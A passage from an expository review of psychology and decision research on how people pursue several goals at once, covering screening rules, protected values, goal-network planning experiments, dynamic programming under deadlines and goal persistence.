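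According to the model with maximums, 84 per cent of the people choosing cameras had at least one upper limit, and 67 per cent rejected cameras for being too cheap. Wamhoff and Baumgartner suggest that these people took a low price as a sign of poor quality. That is plausible, but the model predicted people's choices no better than the model without upper limits. Inferring people's requirements from their choices therefore calls for caution, because two models can predict choices about equally well and still imply different conclusions about whether most people have a particular requirement.

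In *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models*, Gilbride and Allenby later compared screening with elimination by aspects by fitting several models to a commercial survey. A model in which people screened on some features and then weighed all the features did better than elimination by aspects, and about as well as a similar model with conjunctive screening. This counts against the idea that people choose by requirements alone, at least in that survey.

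Bell and colleagues explain why someone who weighs her purposes against each other might still screen out options. In their model of car buyers, the value of a screening rule is the effort it saves minus the expected loss from discarding good cars. Suppose a buyer values the effort of considering each car at £5, and a minimum fuel economy would remove 20 cars from her list. The rule saves her £100 of effort, so she should use it if she expects to lose less than £100 by missing a better car. She applies a separate requirement, but adopts it because of its effect on a combined score. Bell and colleagues do not explain how she sets her minimum levels; they assume she already has them and only chooses which to apply.

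### Values that people refuse to trade

A requirement is strict only if no gain elsewhere could make up for missing it. A camera buyer who rejects everything above £300 might still pay £310 for a much better camera, in which case the limit is not strict. Artinger and colleagues note that separate aspiration levels allow for purposes that people cannot compare on one scale. Moral values are the most obvious candidates.

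Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) gave the name "protected values" to values that people say they would not trade for anything else, especially money. In their questionnaires, people who refused to trade a value also tended to say that destroying a small part of something was as wrong as destroying a large part. This is evidence against a weighted sum, in which a small enough loss can always be offset. It does not fit an aspiration level well either, because the commuter who requires 15 points of exercise cares how much she gets, whereas someone with a protected value objects to taking any part in a certain kind of action.

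Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) found that people also disapprove of others who consider such trades. They described a hospital administrator who had to choose between spending a large sum to save a child's life and spending it on other hospital needs. People thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the child. Someone who expects this reaction has reason to deny that she weighs lives against money, whether or not she does.

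Refusing a trade in a questionnaire is also easy, because the person does not have to give anything up. Someone who says that no amount of money could justify cutting down an old forest may be imagining a developer's profits. A researcher could ask whether she would still refuse if the money paid for a vaccine that saved a thousand children. If she changed her mind, that would suggest she had been weighing the forest against other things, but giving it a very high weight. If she still refused, the researcher would have better evidence of a strict requirement. But she might also be unwilling to trade away the children's lives, and then neither option would meet both of her requirements.

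## Finding one action that serves several goals

A person with several goals often has to choose a combination of activities that each serve only some of them. Suppose a woman wants to do six things on a Saturday: get some exercise, see a friend, spend time outdoors, buy food, buy a birthday present and have her shoes repaired. She can think of three activities.

| Activity | Goals it achieves |
|---|---|
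| Tennis with a friend | 1 exercise, 2 friend, 3 outdoors |
| Street market with a friend | 2 friend, 3 outdoors, 4 food, 5 present |
| Shopping centre | 4 food, 5 present, 6 shoes |

*The Computational Challenges of Means Selection Problems* (Reichman, Lieder and colleagues, 2023) represents problems like this as a network, following goal systems theory. Each activity and each goal is a point, and lines join each activity to the goals it achieves. Any one activity joined to a goal is enough to achieve it, so if she buys food at the market, she gains nothing by buying it again at the shopping centre.

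### Achieving every goal or as many as possible

Computer scientists study two versions of this problem. In Set Cover, the task is to achieve every goal with as few activities as possible. In Maximum Coverage, the task is to achieve as many goals as possible with a limited number of activities.

Set Cover is a form of constrained optimisation, because the woman treats all six goals as requirements and looks for the fewest activities that meet them. Maximum Coverage is a form of joint optimisation, because she maximises a sum in which each goal counts equally, with her available time as an outside limit.

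If she has time for two activities, she should choose tennis and the shopping centre, whether she wants to achieve as many goals as possible or requires all six, since together they achieve all six. If she has time for only one and wants to achieve as many goals as possible, she should go to the market, which achieves four. If she requires all six, no single activity is enough, so she must drop a goal or find more time.

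The market is the best single activity but is not part of the best pair. This makes the problem hard, because she can't judge an activity without knowing what else she will do. With three activities there are only eight combinations, including doing nothing, so she can check them all. With 24 there are about 17 million, and with 40 about a trillion.

Both problems are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case of either one would also provide a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. Reichman and colleagues point out that NP-hardness does not make every case hard. It concerns methods that must work on all possible networks, and the networks people face in daily life may be among the easier ones.

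Someone who satisfices avoids the difficulty only if she has time to spare. If she accepts any plan that achieves all six goals, she can do all three activities. But if she has time for only two, she has to find a pair that achieves everything, and finding a plan within a tight limit is as hard as finding the shortest plan. If she had a fast way to find a plan within any given limit, she could quickly find the shortest one by trying limits of one activity, two, three and so on until she found a plan.

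### Choosing the best next activity

An obvious shortcut, which computer scientists call a greedy method, is to choose the activity that achieves the most goals, then the one that achieves the most of the remaining goals, and so on. The woman would start with the market, which leaves exercise and her shoes. No single activity provides both, so she also has to play tennis and go to the shopping centre, which makes three activities when two would have been enough.

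How much this matters depends on how she treats her goals. If she has time for only two activities, the greedy method achieves five of the six goals. That is a fairly good result if she wants to achieve as many as possible, but a failure if she requires all six. With two activities, the greedy method always achieves at least three quarters of the maximum number of goals. If the best pair achieves six, at least one of the pair must achieve three or more, so her first choice achieves at least three. By the same reasoning, her second choice makes up at least half of the remaining shortfall. With five activities, she always achieves at least 67 per cent of the maximum.

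She might instead plan for her goals separately and combine the plans, but this can fail too. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a rat that wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece, and takes a route past the blue one. If it wants the big piece and a small pink piece, it goes past the pink one instead. Averaging the two routes sends the rat straight to the big piece, and it misses both small ones. To get all three, it has to plan for them together.

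### Three experiments with 24 goals

Reichman and colleagues tested how well people solve such problems. They expected people to do better when the network was more like a tree, a connected network without loops. In the Saturday example, tennis and the market both provide a friend's company and time outdoors, so the lines run in a loop from tennis to the friend, to the market, to the outdoors and back to tennis. A person can make each choice almost independently when there are no loops, but when there are many, each choice affects the value of many other activities.

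Reichman and colleagues' main measure was treewidth, a whole number that is 1 for a tree and higher for more tangled networks. A known method for finding the best solution takes time proportional to 2ʷ × n, where w is the treewidth and n is the number of points in the network. Raising the treewidth from 5 to 14 therefore multiplies the time by 2⁹, or 512. They doubted that people use this complicated method, but thought simpler methods, such as the greedy one, would also work better on tree-like networks.

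They made 20 networks with treewidths from 5 to 14, a measure of how tangled a network is. Each network had 24 activities and 24 goals. Every activity achieved four goals, and any of four activities could achieve a given goal. Achieving all the goals took at least six activities, because five could achieve at most 20.

In the first experiment, 655 people on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw one network. They read about someone with little time and had to help this person achieve all 24 goals with as few activities as possible. They could earn a $2 bonus for finding a best solution. The share who found one fell from more than 90 per cent on the most tree-like network to about 30 per cent on the most tangled.

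In the second experiment, 545 people instead had to achieve as many goals as possible with five activities. In the third, 600 people again had to achieve every goal. The goals were common New Year's resolutions, such as getting in shape and earning more money, and a list beside each activity replaced the lines of the network.

The table shows how the share of people who found a best solution varied across the 20 networks. A correlation of 1 means two rankings match exactly, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means no overall tendency for them to rise or fall together. The last column uses the number of orders in which a person could pick activities and reach a best solution.

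| Task | People | Correlation with treewidth | Correlation with ways to reach a best solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal, fewest activities | 655 | −0.59 | 0.55 |
| Most goals, five activities | 545 | −0.48 | 0.73 |
| Every goal, fewest activities, named goals | 600 | −0.76 | 0.56 |

People did worse on more tangled networks in all three experiments. Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the reason, because in the first two experiments people rated their motivation to find the best solution at about 8 out of 9, and no lower on the harder networks. But treewidth may not be the only reason, or even the main one. When people had five activities, their success depended more closely on the number of best solutions than on treewidth. Someone who chooses fairly well but not perfectly is more likely to hit on a best solution if there are many of them. These explanations are difficult to separate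 with only 20 networks.

In a follow-up experiment, the goals had different values, and people chose five activities to achieve the highest total. Only 7 per cent found the best solution, even though the researchers had given them the values, and treewidth no longer made a detectable difference. Of all the tasks, this is the closest to joint optimisation with weights. The 7 per cent figure may exaggerate the difficulty, because usually only one plan is best when goals have different values, whereas several often tie when all goals count equally. A person could therefore miss the best plan and still come close.

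These experiments measure what people can do when told what to aim for. The researchers supplied the goals, showed which activities achieved them and offered money for the best solution. They also decided whether people should achieve every goal or as many as possible, so the results can't show which aim people would choose for themselves. To learn what people do unprompted, a researcher could show them goals and activities without mentioning the number of activities, let them keep any time they saved, and see whether they looked for activities that served several goals.

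Reichman and colleagues expect real life to be harder, because people may not know all their goals or which activities would serve them, and they have to keep the whole network in mind. However, a person may be choosing among six activities rather than 24, and her goals may be less interconnected. Reichman and colleagues suggest measuring people's actual networks of goals, which would show how often people face the harder kind of problem.

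### How far ahead people look

The greedy method fails because it ignores what remains to be done after the next step. *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs* (Binder, Mattar and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people consider the remaining work when they divide a task into parts. Participants used blocks of four shapes to build on-screen towers that matched a given outline. They couldn't move a block after placing it, so a poor start could make the tower impossible to finish.

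The researchers scored each part of a tower that a person might build next as

U = P − λ × C

Here P is the share of the whole tower that the part completes, C is the effort of working out how to build that part, and λ is the weight on effort. The researchers estimated C by counting the arrangements of blocks that a computer program considered before it found a solution. This count was a reasonable guide to how long people took to plan.

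In simulations on 500 towers, a planner that considered only the next part reached a dead end on 68 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent for a planner that also considered the part after that. On the towers that all the planners could complete, looking one part further ahead also reduced the effort of working out where to put the blocks, from 13.6 arrangements to 9.0. Dividing up the whole tower in advance reduced it only slightly more, to 8.6. But the planner that considered two parts had to compare about 1,140 possible parts on average, ten times as many as the planner that considered one.

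People can judge how hard a part is without solving it. In one experiment, 79 people chose which of two equally large parts would be easier to complete quickly. They chose the easier one 73 per cent of the time and took 6.7 seconds to decide, less than the 10 seconds or so that people in an earlier experiment had needed to plan one such part.

To test whether people also consider later difficulties, the researchers offered pairs of parts that were about equal in size and immediate difficulty but differed in how hard they made the rest of the tower to build. They ran this experiment twice, with 100 people each time, and participants had to finish the tower. In both groups, models that included later effort predicted the choices better than a model based only on the next part, so people seem to look at least one part beyond the next. It is unclear how much further they look. Planning two parts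 ahead and planning the whole tower fitted one group's choices equally well, and planning two parts ahead fitted the other group's slightly better, but the researchers had not chosen the pairs to distinguish between these strategies.

About half of the people said they usually or always considered later parts, and about a quarter said they rarely or never did. Including later effort did not reliably improve the predictions for that quarter. Even the best models left much of the predictable variation in people's choices unexplained.

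Models that counted only progress or only effort predicted choices less well than models that combined the two, which supports resource rationality. But the participants' only purpose was to finish the tower. Someone who can balance progress on one task against mental effort may still have no settled way to balance exercise against speed.

### Pursuing several subgoals at once

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022) argues that people divide large tasks into subgoals because smaller problems take less effort to plan. But someone who concentrates on one subgoal may miss an action that serves two. For example, a host preparing for guests has to take out the rubbish and bring in chairs from the garden. If he thinks only about the rubbish, he comes back empty-handed and has to go out again for the chairs.

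In *Compositional subgoal representations* (2019), Correa, Callaway and colleagues proposed that people pursue several subgoals at once. Their model of planning with combined subgoals explained people's behaviour better than a model that takes subgoals one at a time, and better than models without subgoals that look only a limited number of steps ahead. They also found a limit to how many subgoals a person can pursue together, which varied from person to person.

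This is evidence that people can look for one action that serves two ends. It also suggests that a person might combine two or three goals and leave the rest for later, rather than attend to goals in turn, as Cyert and March's managers do, or plan for everything together. With the Saturday goals, someone who considered exercise and her shoes together would see that no single activity provides both, and that she needs tennis and the shopping centre. She would then find that these two also achieve everything else. But subgoals are steps towards one result. The host needs both the chairs and an empty bin before his guests arrive, so he does not have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

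Li and McClelland, in *A weighted constraint satisfaction approach to human goal-directed decision making*, tested whether people weigh several considerations at once or deal with them separately. Their participants moved a block through a maze by the shortest route. One wall stood near the start and another near the goal, and the best first move depended on both. For example, going up might save four steps at the first wall but add two at the second, for a net saving of two.

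In the first experiment, the 95 people analysed chose the best direction about 92 per cent of the time when there was one. When the two walls favoured different directions, a model in which each wall had a graded effect on the choice fitted people's choices and response times fairly well. The best-fitting version gave the wall near the start about 1.13 times the weight of the wall near the goal, although a step saved is worth the same anywhere on the route.

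The second experiment, with 100 people, made this maze the first part of a larger one. People had to pass through a gap where the goal had been and continue to a final goal. The position of the final goal slightly affected people's choices, although it made no difference to the best first move. Someone who solved the first part separately would have ignored it. In the best-fitting model, the wall near the start had a weight of 1.27, the wall near the gap 1.04 and the final goal 0.31. People chose the best direction less often than in the simple maze (88 per cent of the time, compared with 92) and took about 0.4 seconds longer.

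The more accurate half of the participants gave the final goal a weight of 0.08, while the less accurate half gave it 0.68. Li and McClelland conclude that people adjust how much each consideration counts rather than simply switching some of them off, although they accept that people may sometimes divide up a problem completely. The final goal was visible throughout and looked the same as the goal in the simple maze, which may have drawn attention to it. The researchers preregistered a plan for the second experiment but developed the reported analyses after they had the data.

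Joint optimisation requires weighing considerations by degree, and people came close to doing this well in this task. But the considerations were all parts of one route problem, not separate purposes, and each affected the result in the same unit, steps. The task therefore determined how much one consideration counted against another, as it did in Caplin, Dean and Martin's experiment, which used sums of money.

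### How an extra goal narrows the choice

Having a second goal in mind can narrow people's options. The commuter, for example, has three options that are fast enough, but she rules out the car once she also wants some exercise. Köpetz and colleagues tested this kind of narrowing in five experiments.

Someone with separate requirements should narrow her choice as she adds more of them, since each new requirement can only remove options. Someone who wants to serve as many goals as possible may also narrow her choice when she adds a goal. If speed is her only goal, the car, the bus and the electric bicycle each serve one goal, so she has no reason to exclude any of them. Once she also wants exercise, the bus and the electric bicycle serve two goals, so she drops the car, which still serves only one. Narrowing therefore shows that the second goal matters to her, but it doesn't show whether she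 treats that goal as a requirement or adds it to a total.

In an earlier dissertation on the same effect, *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit*, Köpetz (2007) reports that the narrowing depends partly on how feasible people think it is to find a means that serves both goals. People cut down their options substantially when this seemed moderately feasible, but not when it seemed very feasible or fairly unfeasible. When it is very feasible, perhaps most of the means to the main goal also serve the other, so there is little to exclude. When it is fairly unfeasible, people seem to stop insisting on the second goal, much as Simon's aspiration levels fall when a search is hard. Someone who counts how many goals each option serves would also stop narrowing in that case, because every option would then serve only one.

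The other condition is strong commitment to the main goal. Highly committed people suppressed the second goal and accepted as many means as they would have without it. A commuter desperate to be on time for a job interview will consider driving even though it gives her no exercise. If exercise were a strict requirement, she would still rule out the car. A fixed weight on exercise doesn't fit the finding well either, because the second goal seems to drop out of the decision. The finding fits better with Ellis's view that people attend to different purposes in different situations.

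People may also serve goals that nobody has mentioned. In *Multifinality in Implicit Choice*, Chun, Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues (2011) used five experiments to investigate whether people who choose something for a stated goal are also trying to fulfil unstated ones. This kind of design comes closer to unprompted behaviour than instructing participants to achieve several goals, because nobody tells them to find an option that serves both the stated and unstated goals. Even if people choose such an option, they may be adding up the benefits, requiring that both goals be met, or using the unstated goal only to break a tie.

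### Why serving more goals can make a means seem worse

A second benefit can make an activity less attractive, which would not happen if people simply added up benefits. Ying Zhang, Ayelet Fishbach and Arie Kruglanski (2007) found that people judged a means to be less effective for a goal when they learned that it also served another goal. For example, they might expect exercise to do less for their weight if they hear that it also slows ageing. Fishbach calls this the dilution principle.

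According to an idea from memory research, people associate a means less strongly with each goal when it serves more goals. Goal systems theory assumes that people judge how well a means works partly by the strength of this association, so cycling may seem less effective for fitness once people also associate it with saving money and clean air.

People may also hold this belief because a tool that does two jobs often does each less well than a specialised one. In one of Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski's experiments, people who had written with a pen and also used its built-in laser pointer were less likely to choose the pen later, when they only needed to write, than people who had only written with it. Both groups had written with the same kind of pen, so they had no obvious reason to differ about how well it wrote.

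Later researchers also cite a 2012 study by Edward Orehek and colleagues in support of the effect. Kruglanski was an author of both studies, so a large independent replication of the original experiments would be stronger evidence.

Dilution affects the two main accounts differently. Suppose a commuter rates cycling at 8 out of 10 for fitness, but only 6 once she learns that it also saves money. If she adds the benefits together, cycling becomes more attractive as long as she values the saving at more than 2 points. If she requires at least 7 for fitness, she now rejects cycling, although the exercise is the same. A researcher who saw her reject it might conclude that she did not care about money, when she had changed her mind about how much exercise cycling provides.

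Dilution could also lead people to do more activities than they need. Someone who doubts that an hour of tennis with a friend is proper exercise may go for a run as well. Reichman and colleagues left little room for such doubts in their experiments, because they told people that one activity was enough to achieve each goal linked to it. To see how much dilution adds to the difficulty of planning, a researcher could have people rate for themselves how well each activity serves each goal, and then check whether they choose more activities than those ratings justify.

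## Dividing effort between goals over time

When no single action serves all of a person's goals, she has to divide her time between them, often under a deadline. Each step mainly advances one goal, and its success may depend partly on luck. The best next step depends on how far she is from each goal and how much time she has left.

### Working back from the deadline

Dynamic programming, a method for finding the best plan in such cases, works backwards from the deadline, as the house seller did to set his acceptance prices. *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals* (Ballard, Yeo and colleagues, 2016) explains it with the example of a consultant who has ten weeks to finish two projects. Each project has three tasks: consulting the people involved, analysing data and writing a report. Every week she gives one project priority. She then has an 80 per cent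 chance of completing that project's next task and, independently, a 30 per cent chance of completing the other project's next task, perhaps because a colleague works on it. The value of the final result is the number of projects she finishes.

Suppose project A needs only its report, while project B still needs its analysis and its report. The table shows what she can expect with one week left, in this position and three others.

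| Tasks left on A | Tasks left on B | Best priority | Projects finished, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | B | 1.8 |
| 0 | 2 | Either | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | Either | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | A | 0.8 |

In the last row she can't finish B in time, so she should work on A.

Now suppose she is in the same position, with one task left on A and two on B, but has two weeks. If she gives B priority this week, she has a 24 per cent chance of completing a task on both projects, 56 per cent on B only, 6 per cent on A only and 14 per cent on neither. Each of these results puts her in one of the positions in the table, so she can expect to finish

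0.24 × 1.8 + 0.56 × 1.1 + 0.06 × 1.0 + 0.14 × 0.8 = 1.22 projects

If she gives A priority, the 56 and 6 per cent swap and the answer is 1.17. So she should work on the project that is further behind when two weeks are left, and on the nearly finished one when one week is left. To plan all ten weeks, she would repeat the calculation for each week and each of the 16 positions the two projects can be in.

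Starting with B gives the consultant a 33 per cent chance of finishing both projects and an 11 per cent chance of finishing neither. Starting with A lowers those chances to 21 and 4 per cent. A consultant who regards both projects as requirements should start with B, and one who mainly wants to finish at least one should start with A. Dynamic programming can find the best plan for either consultant, but only once she has decided how much she values each result.

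### Gains and losses

Ballard and colleagues compared people's choices with the best plan in a computer task. Twenty people each played 144 rounds of 11 to 24 decisions. In half the rounds they had two approach goals: to collect at least ten blue points and at least ten green points. Each decision favoured one colour, giving an 80 per cent chance of a point in that colour and a 20 per cent chance of a point in the other. The screen showed these probabilities throughout. People earned 3 pence for each goal they achieved.

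In the other rounds they had two avoidance goals. They started with more than ten points of each colour and tried not to lose them, and they lost 3 pence for each colour that ended at nine or below. They needed ten points of each colour in both versions, but they were trying to gain money in one and to keep it in the other.

The researchers also varied how hard it was to achieve both goals. Favouring the colour that is behind works best when both goals are easy to achieve, since the other will probably succeed anyway. When achieving both is almost impossible, the best strategy is to favour the colour that is ahead and make sure of one.

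People favoured the colour that was behind about 45 per cent of the time when pursuing gains and about 65 per cent of the time when avoiding losses. Compared with the best plan, they did so too rarely with gains and slightly too often with losses. Ballard and colleagues had predicted this from prospect theory, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of risky choice, in which people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose.

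One possible reason is that a second success adds less pleasure than the first, and a second failure less pain, which can make people cautious about gains and bold about losses. Suppose the consultant with two weeks left values a second finished project half as much as the first. Starting with A, the cautious choice, is then slightly better, with an average value of 1.07 against 1.06 for B. If she instead thinks about failures, and a second failure hurts half as much as the first, starting with B, the bold choice, is better, with an average loss of 0.73 against 0.81 for A.

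Ballard and colleagues also mention other explanations, which their experiment does not separate. People may underestimate their chance of achieving both goals when pursuing gains and overestimate it when avoiding losses, or they may care more about avoiding a bad result than achieving a good one. Prospect theory also has a mixed record when people make a series of decisions. In one two-stage gambling experiment, people took more risks with gains if they had just won.

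It is debatable whether the participants were making mistakes. Calling one plan the best assumes that the second 3 pence is worth as much as the first, and someone who values them differently has a different aim. But if a person's aim changes when the experimenter describes the same pennies as losses, it is hard to say that the person is maximising one fixed score.

### Rules of thumb early, planning late

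Working back from a distant deadline takes a lot of calculation, and the result may hardly matter because so much can still change. Ott, Marković and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit*, expected people to follow a rule of thumb at first and plan more carefully as the deadline approached.

In one experiment, 89 people played 60 rounds of 15 turns each. On every turn, a person accepted or rejected an offer. Half the offers would add a point to one of two totals, A or B, and the others would move a point from one total to the other. A person earned 5 cents if only one total reached ten points by the end of the round and 10 cents if both did.

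People's responses to offers to move a point from one total to the other showed whether they were trying to keep the totals balanced or complete one first. For example, someone might have nine points in each total, with three turns left, and be offered the chance to move a point from B to A. If she accepts, she reaches the goal of ten in A but needs two more points in B, and her chance of getting both in the last two turns is 1 in 16. If she refuses, she needs one point in each total, in either order, and her chance of getting them in those two turns is 1 in 8. Refusing is better if she wants to reach both goals, but accepting guarantees one.

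On the first turn, 42 per cent of these choices differed from those of a computer player that planned the whole round perfectly, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing. By the last turn, the figure was 4 per cent. The early errors reduced earnings only slightly, and people earned 388.5 cents on average, 4 per cent less than the computer player's 405.

This pattern does not by itself show that people changed their method. In the first third of a round, the better choice was worth only about 0.12 cents more than the other on average, compared with 0.89 cents in the last third. Someone who planned every turn but sometimes ignored small differences would also make most of her errors early. Ott and colleagues therefore fitted a formula to each person's choices:

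probability of a balancing choice = 1 / (1 + e^−(β × D + θ))

Here D is how many more cents the balancing choice is worth according to full planning, β is how strongly the person responds to that difference, and θ is her general preference for balance. For a typical participant, β was 1.82 and θ was 0.55. This person makes the balancing choice 58 per cent of the time when completing one goal first is worth 0.12 cents more, and 26 per cent of the time when it is worth 0.89 cents more. Her general preference therefore matters most early in a round, and the results of planning matter most near the end.

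Of the 89 people, 68 clearly preferred to keep the totals balanced and six clearly preferred to complete one goal first, as Cyert and March's managers might. The other 15 had no clear preference. The strategies people described afterwards broadly agreed with these estimates.

The evidence that people use a rule of thumb is good, but the evidence that they save effort by not planning early is weaker. The formula uses the result of full planning on every turn, so it also describes someone who always plans and has a slight bias towards balance. As Ott and colleagues point out, a player who followed their formula exactly would save no thought. To show that people start planning only later, researchers would need to measure planning itself, for example by recording how long people think or which future offers they look up.

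Having little time to think also seems to make people simplify. In *Pursuing Multiple Goals under Time Pressure*, Alister, Ballard and Herbert (2021) used a game in which people repeatedly chose which goal to work on. When people had little time for each choice, most followed a simple rule based on the goals' deadlines and neglected other relevant information. This rule could not have helped in Ott and colleagues' task, where both goals had the same deadline, so the rule people fall back on probably depends on what the task makes easy to see.

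### Pass marks built into the reward

The two experiments with a target of ten cannot show whether people set their own aspiration levels, because the researchers paid participants for reaching a pass mark on each goal. In Ott and colleagues' task, the tenth A point could earn a person 5 cents, while an eleventh was useful only as a spare that could be moved to B. Someone who stopped collecting A points at ten and turned to B might be satisficing, with an aspiration level of ten for each goal, but someone who wanted only to earn as much as possible would do the same.

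People earned half the money for reaching only one of the two levels, whereas constrained satisficing requires both. When both goals were very hard to reach, people made too many balancing choices, but they still completed exactly one goal in 93 per cent of rounds. They could have lowered their aspirations, as Simon expected, or wanted the 5 cents for completing one goal.

A researcher could avoid the problem by paying one cent for every point in either total and describing ten only as "a good score". An optimiser would ignore the number, but a person who adopted it as an aspiration level would switch to the other total after reaching ten, even if points there were harder to get. The farm experiment of Prystawski and colleagues also had no pass marks, because every step closer to the targets improved the score.

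### Keeping two assets in balance

In *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues (2019) had people collect two assets over a series of choices and paid them according to whichever total was smaller. How much of one asset was enough therefore depended on how much a person had of the other, not on a fixed target. Someone with 12 units of one asset and 8 of the other would gain nothing for now from 5 more of the first, but 2 more of the second would raise her pay.

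Ott and colleagues report that a model with a planning horizon of about 7.5 turns best fitted people's choices in this study, although a horizon of 20 would have been optimal. A person with many turns left can accept a large gain in either asset and restore the balance later, but someone who looks only seven or eight turns ahead has reason to restore it sooner and may pass up the larger gain.

Juechems and colleagues also scanned people's brains during the task. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area that researchers often link to a common scale of value, reflected how far a choice corrected the imbalance rather than the total amount received. This is evidence against the area simply adding up rewards, but it doesn't rule out a common scale, because people earned money by correcting the imbalance.

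The task removes the fixed pass mark but still rewards balance. A person who kept the two assets level might therefore have been following a general preference for balance, like most of Ott and colleagues' participants, or just trying to earn more.

### Dividing attention under an explicit pay-off

Other experiments give people points for two tasks and add the points together. These studies can show how close people come to the best division of effort when they know that both tasks count towards one total. Like Caplin, Dean and Martin's experiment with sums of money, they can't show whether people have weights of their own.

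Janssen, Everaert and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of rewards on (sub-)optimal interleaving*, rewarded people without setting any pass marks. People had to hit 50 cartoon moles on a screen and could divide them as they liked between two windows. In one condition, every mole in the first window earned 2 points. In the second window, the first mole earned 16 points, the next 13.44, and each later mole less than the one before. The best plan was to hit 12 moles in the second window and the other 38 in the first, because the twelfth mole in the second window earned about 2.4 points and the thirteenth slightly less than 2.

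In a harder condition, rewards still fell in one window but rose in the other, from 0.03 points for the first mole to more than 11 for the fiftieth. The best plan was to hit seven moles in the window with falling rewards and 43 in the other. Someone who tries the window with rising rewards for a few moles earns almost nothing and has little reason to stay.

When one window paid a constant 2 points, 83 per cent of the 48 people in the first experiment found the best division in at least one of their last five attempts. Only 42 per cent did so in the harder condition, and only 10 per cent used the best division in all five. In the easier condition, people could find it without comparing whole divisions, by changing windows when a mole paid less than 2 points. Their success is therefore compatible with a simple stopping rule whose threshold happened to be right. In the harder condition, where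 the reward for the next mole was a poor guide, most people did not find the best division consistently. They also had less to gain from it, since it earned 113.5 points and an even split earned about 103.

In *Dividing Attention Between Tasks*, Farmer, Janssen and colleagues (2017) had twenty students choose when to switch between two tasks that both needed attention. The students typed digits in one window while a cursor drifted inside a circle in another, and they could see only one window at a time. Each correct digit earned 10 points and each error lost 5. If the cursor left the circle while a student was typing, the student lost half or all of the points from that spell of typing, or a fixed 500, depending on the condition. The researchers did not tell students the exact rules, but students saw their score after each spell.

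A student can lose points by checking the cursor too often, which wastes time, or too seldom, which risks a penalty if it escapes. For a student with average typing speed and accuracy, when the cursor moves fast and its escape wipes out all the points from that spell of typing, the study's formulas give about 1,200 points in two minutes for one-second spells, 1,730 for three-second spells and 1,530 for six-second spells. The best length also depends on the student's skill, so Farmer and colleagues calculated it separately for each student. *Strategic Adaptation to Task Characteristics, Incentives, and Individual Differences in Dual-Tasking*, an earlier experiment with a similar task, took the same approach.

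Students adjusted the length of their typing spells in the right direction. They typed for about two seconds longer when the cursor moved slowly, and for about one second less when they lost 500 points for an escape than when they lost half the points from the spell. Farmer and colleagues estimate that students could earn about 94 per cent of the maximum on average with the spell lengths they chose. Their actual scores were lower, at 82 to 88 per cent of the predicted best in five of the six conditions.

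The 94 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because in most conditions many lengths earned almost the same score. When the cursor moved slowly and an escape cost half the points, students switched more than three seconds earlier than was best, yet their choice could earn 96 per cent of the maximum. In the conditions with a fast cursor and a 500-point penalty, however, only lengths within a range of less than half a second came within 2 per cent of the best score, and students averaged 323 points against a predicted 1,240.

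The students could have earned even more than 1,240 points under the 500-point penalty. The penalty applied only once per spell, so a student could type for the whole two minutes without looking at the cursor and lose only 500 points. At the average speed and accuracy, that would have earned about 2,300 points. The students instead seem to have looked for the best way of attending to both tasks. They may have treated some attention to the cursor as a requirement, or never thought of ignoring it. In a second experiment, which gave people more practice, they settled on a strategy within two or three minutes and kept to it until the pay-off changed.

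Typing has no pass mark in this task, because every correct digit counts, but the edge of the circle is a threshold that the researchers chose, and a cursor just inside it incurs no penalty. The mole experiment is a cleaner test of whether people can balance two rewards by degree. Participants could do so when the rewards made the right moment to switch easy to notice.

### Staying with a goal too long

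The best plan at the start may not remain the best when circumstances change. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, studied this with a card game in which people collected three kinds of token. Seven tokens of one kind made a set worth 10 points, and an incomplete set earned nothing. One kind was easier to get than the others, and the easiest kind changed every 30 rounds. People could switch freely between kinds and kept all their tokens.

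Suppose a player needs two more hats, with a 20 per cent chance of getting one each round, and five more cats, with an 80 per cent chance. The hats will take ten rounds on average and the cats a little over six, so she should collect cats first, even though she needs fewer hats.

Aenugu and O'Doherty compared people with a computer player that estimated how soon it could complete each set. When the computer player chose a set other than the one with the most progress, people more often chose the one with the most progress. As a result, they completed fewer sets than the computer player, particularly when one kind of token was much easier to get. Telling people the size of the difference in probabilities reduced this tendency but did not remove it.

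This result is also harder to interpret because only complete sets earned points, so favouring a nearly complete one was often sensible. The set with the most progress differed from the easiest one to add to in about 60 per cent of rounds, but from the computer player's choice in only about 40 per cent. Counting every failure to switch to the easier set as a mistake would therefore exaggerate people's stubbornness. Some of that stubbornness was still a real bias, which Aenugu and O'Doherty explain by "momentum". In their model, progress towards a goal adds to its value, and the added value lasts after the progress has slowed.

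People also persist with a goal when the task has no pass marks and they have collected nothing. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had 50 people move a figure across a grid to either of two equally good restaurants in as few steps as possible. Occasionally the figure drifted off course. In the final round, as soon as a person had shown which restaurant she was heading for, the researchers made the figure drift so that the other one was closer. Of the 50 people, 35 continued to their original restaurant. A computer planner designed only to reach either restaurant efficiently never continued to its original restaurant in 50 runs.

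Reaching one restaurant was enough, so the experiment does not show how people combine two purposes. It does show that people, unlike the optimal planner, don't always compare their chosen goal with the alternative again at every step. This could save effort. In a later replication, people took on average only 1.24 more steps than necessary in the final round, and working out the route again might have taken more effort than those extra steps. *Investigating the Role of Representation Switching Costs in Goal Persistence Bias* tests the similar idea that changing goals takes mental effort because a person has to look at the same things in a new way. Its 67 participants also tended to stay with a goal too long. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly add in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that commitment may protect a decision from distraction and keep people motivated when rewards are far off.

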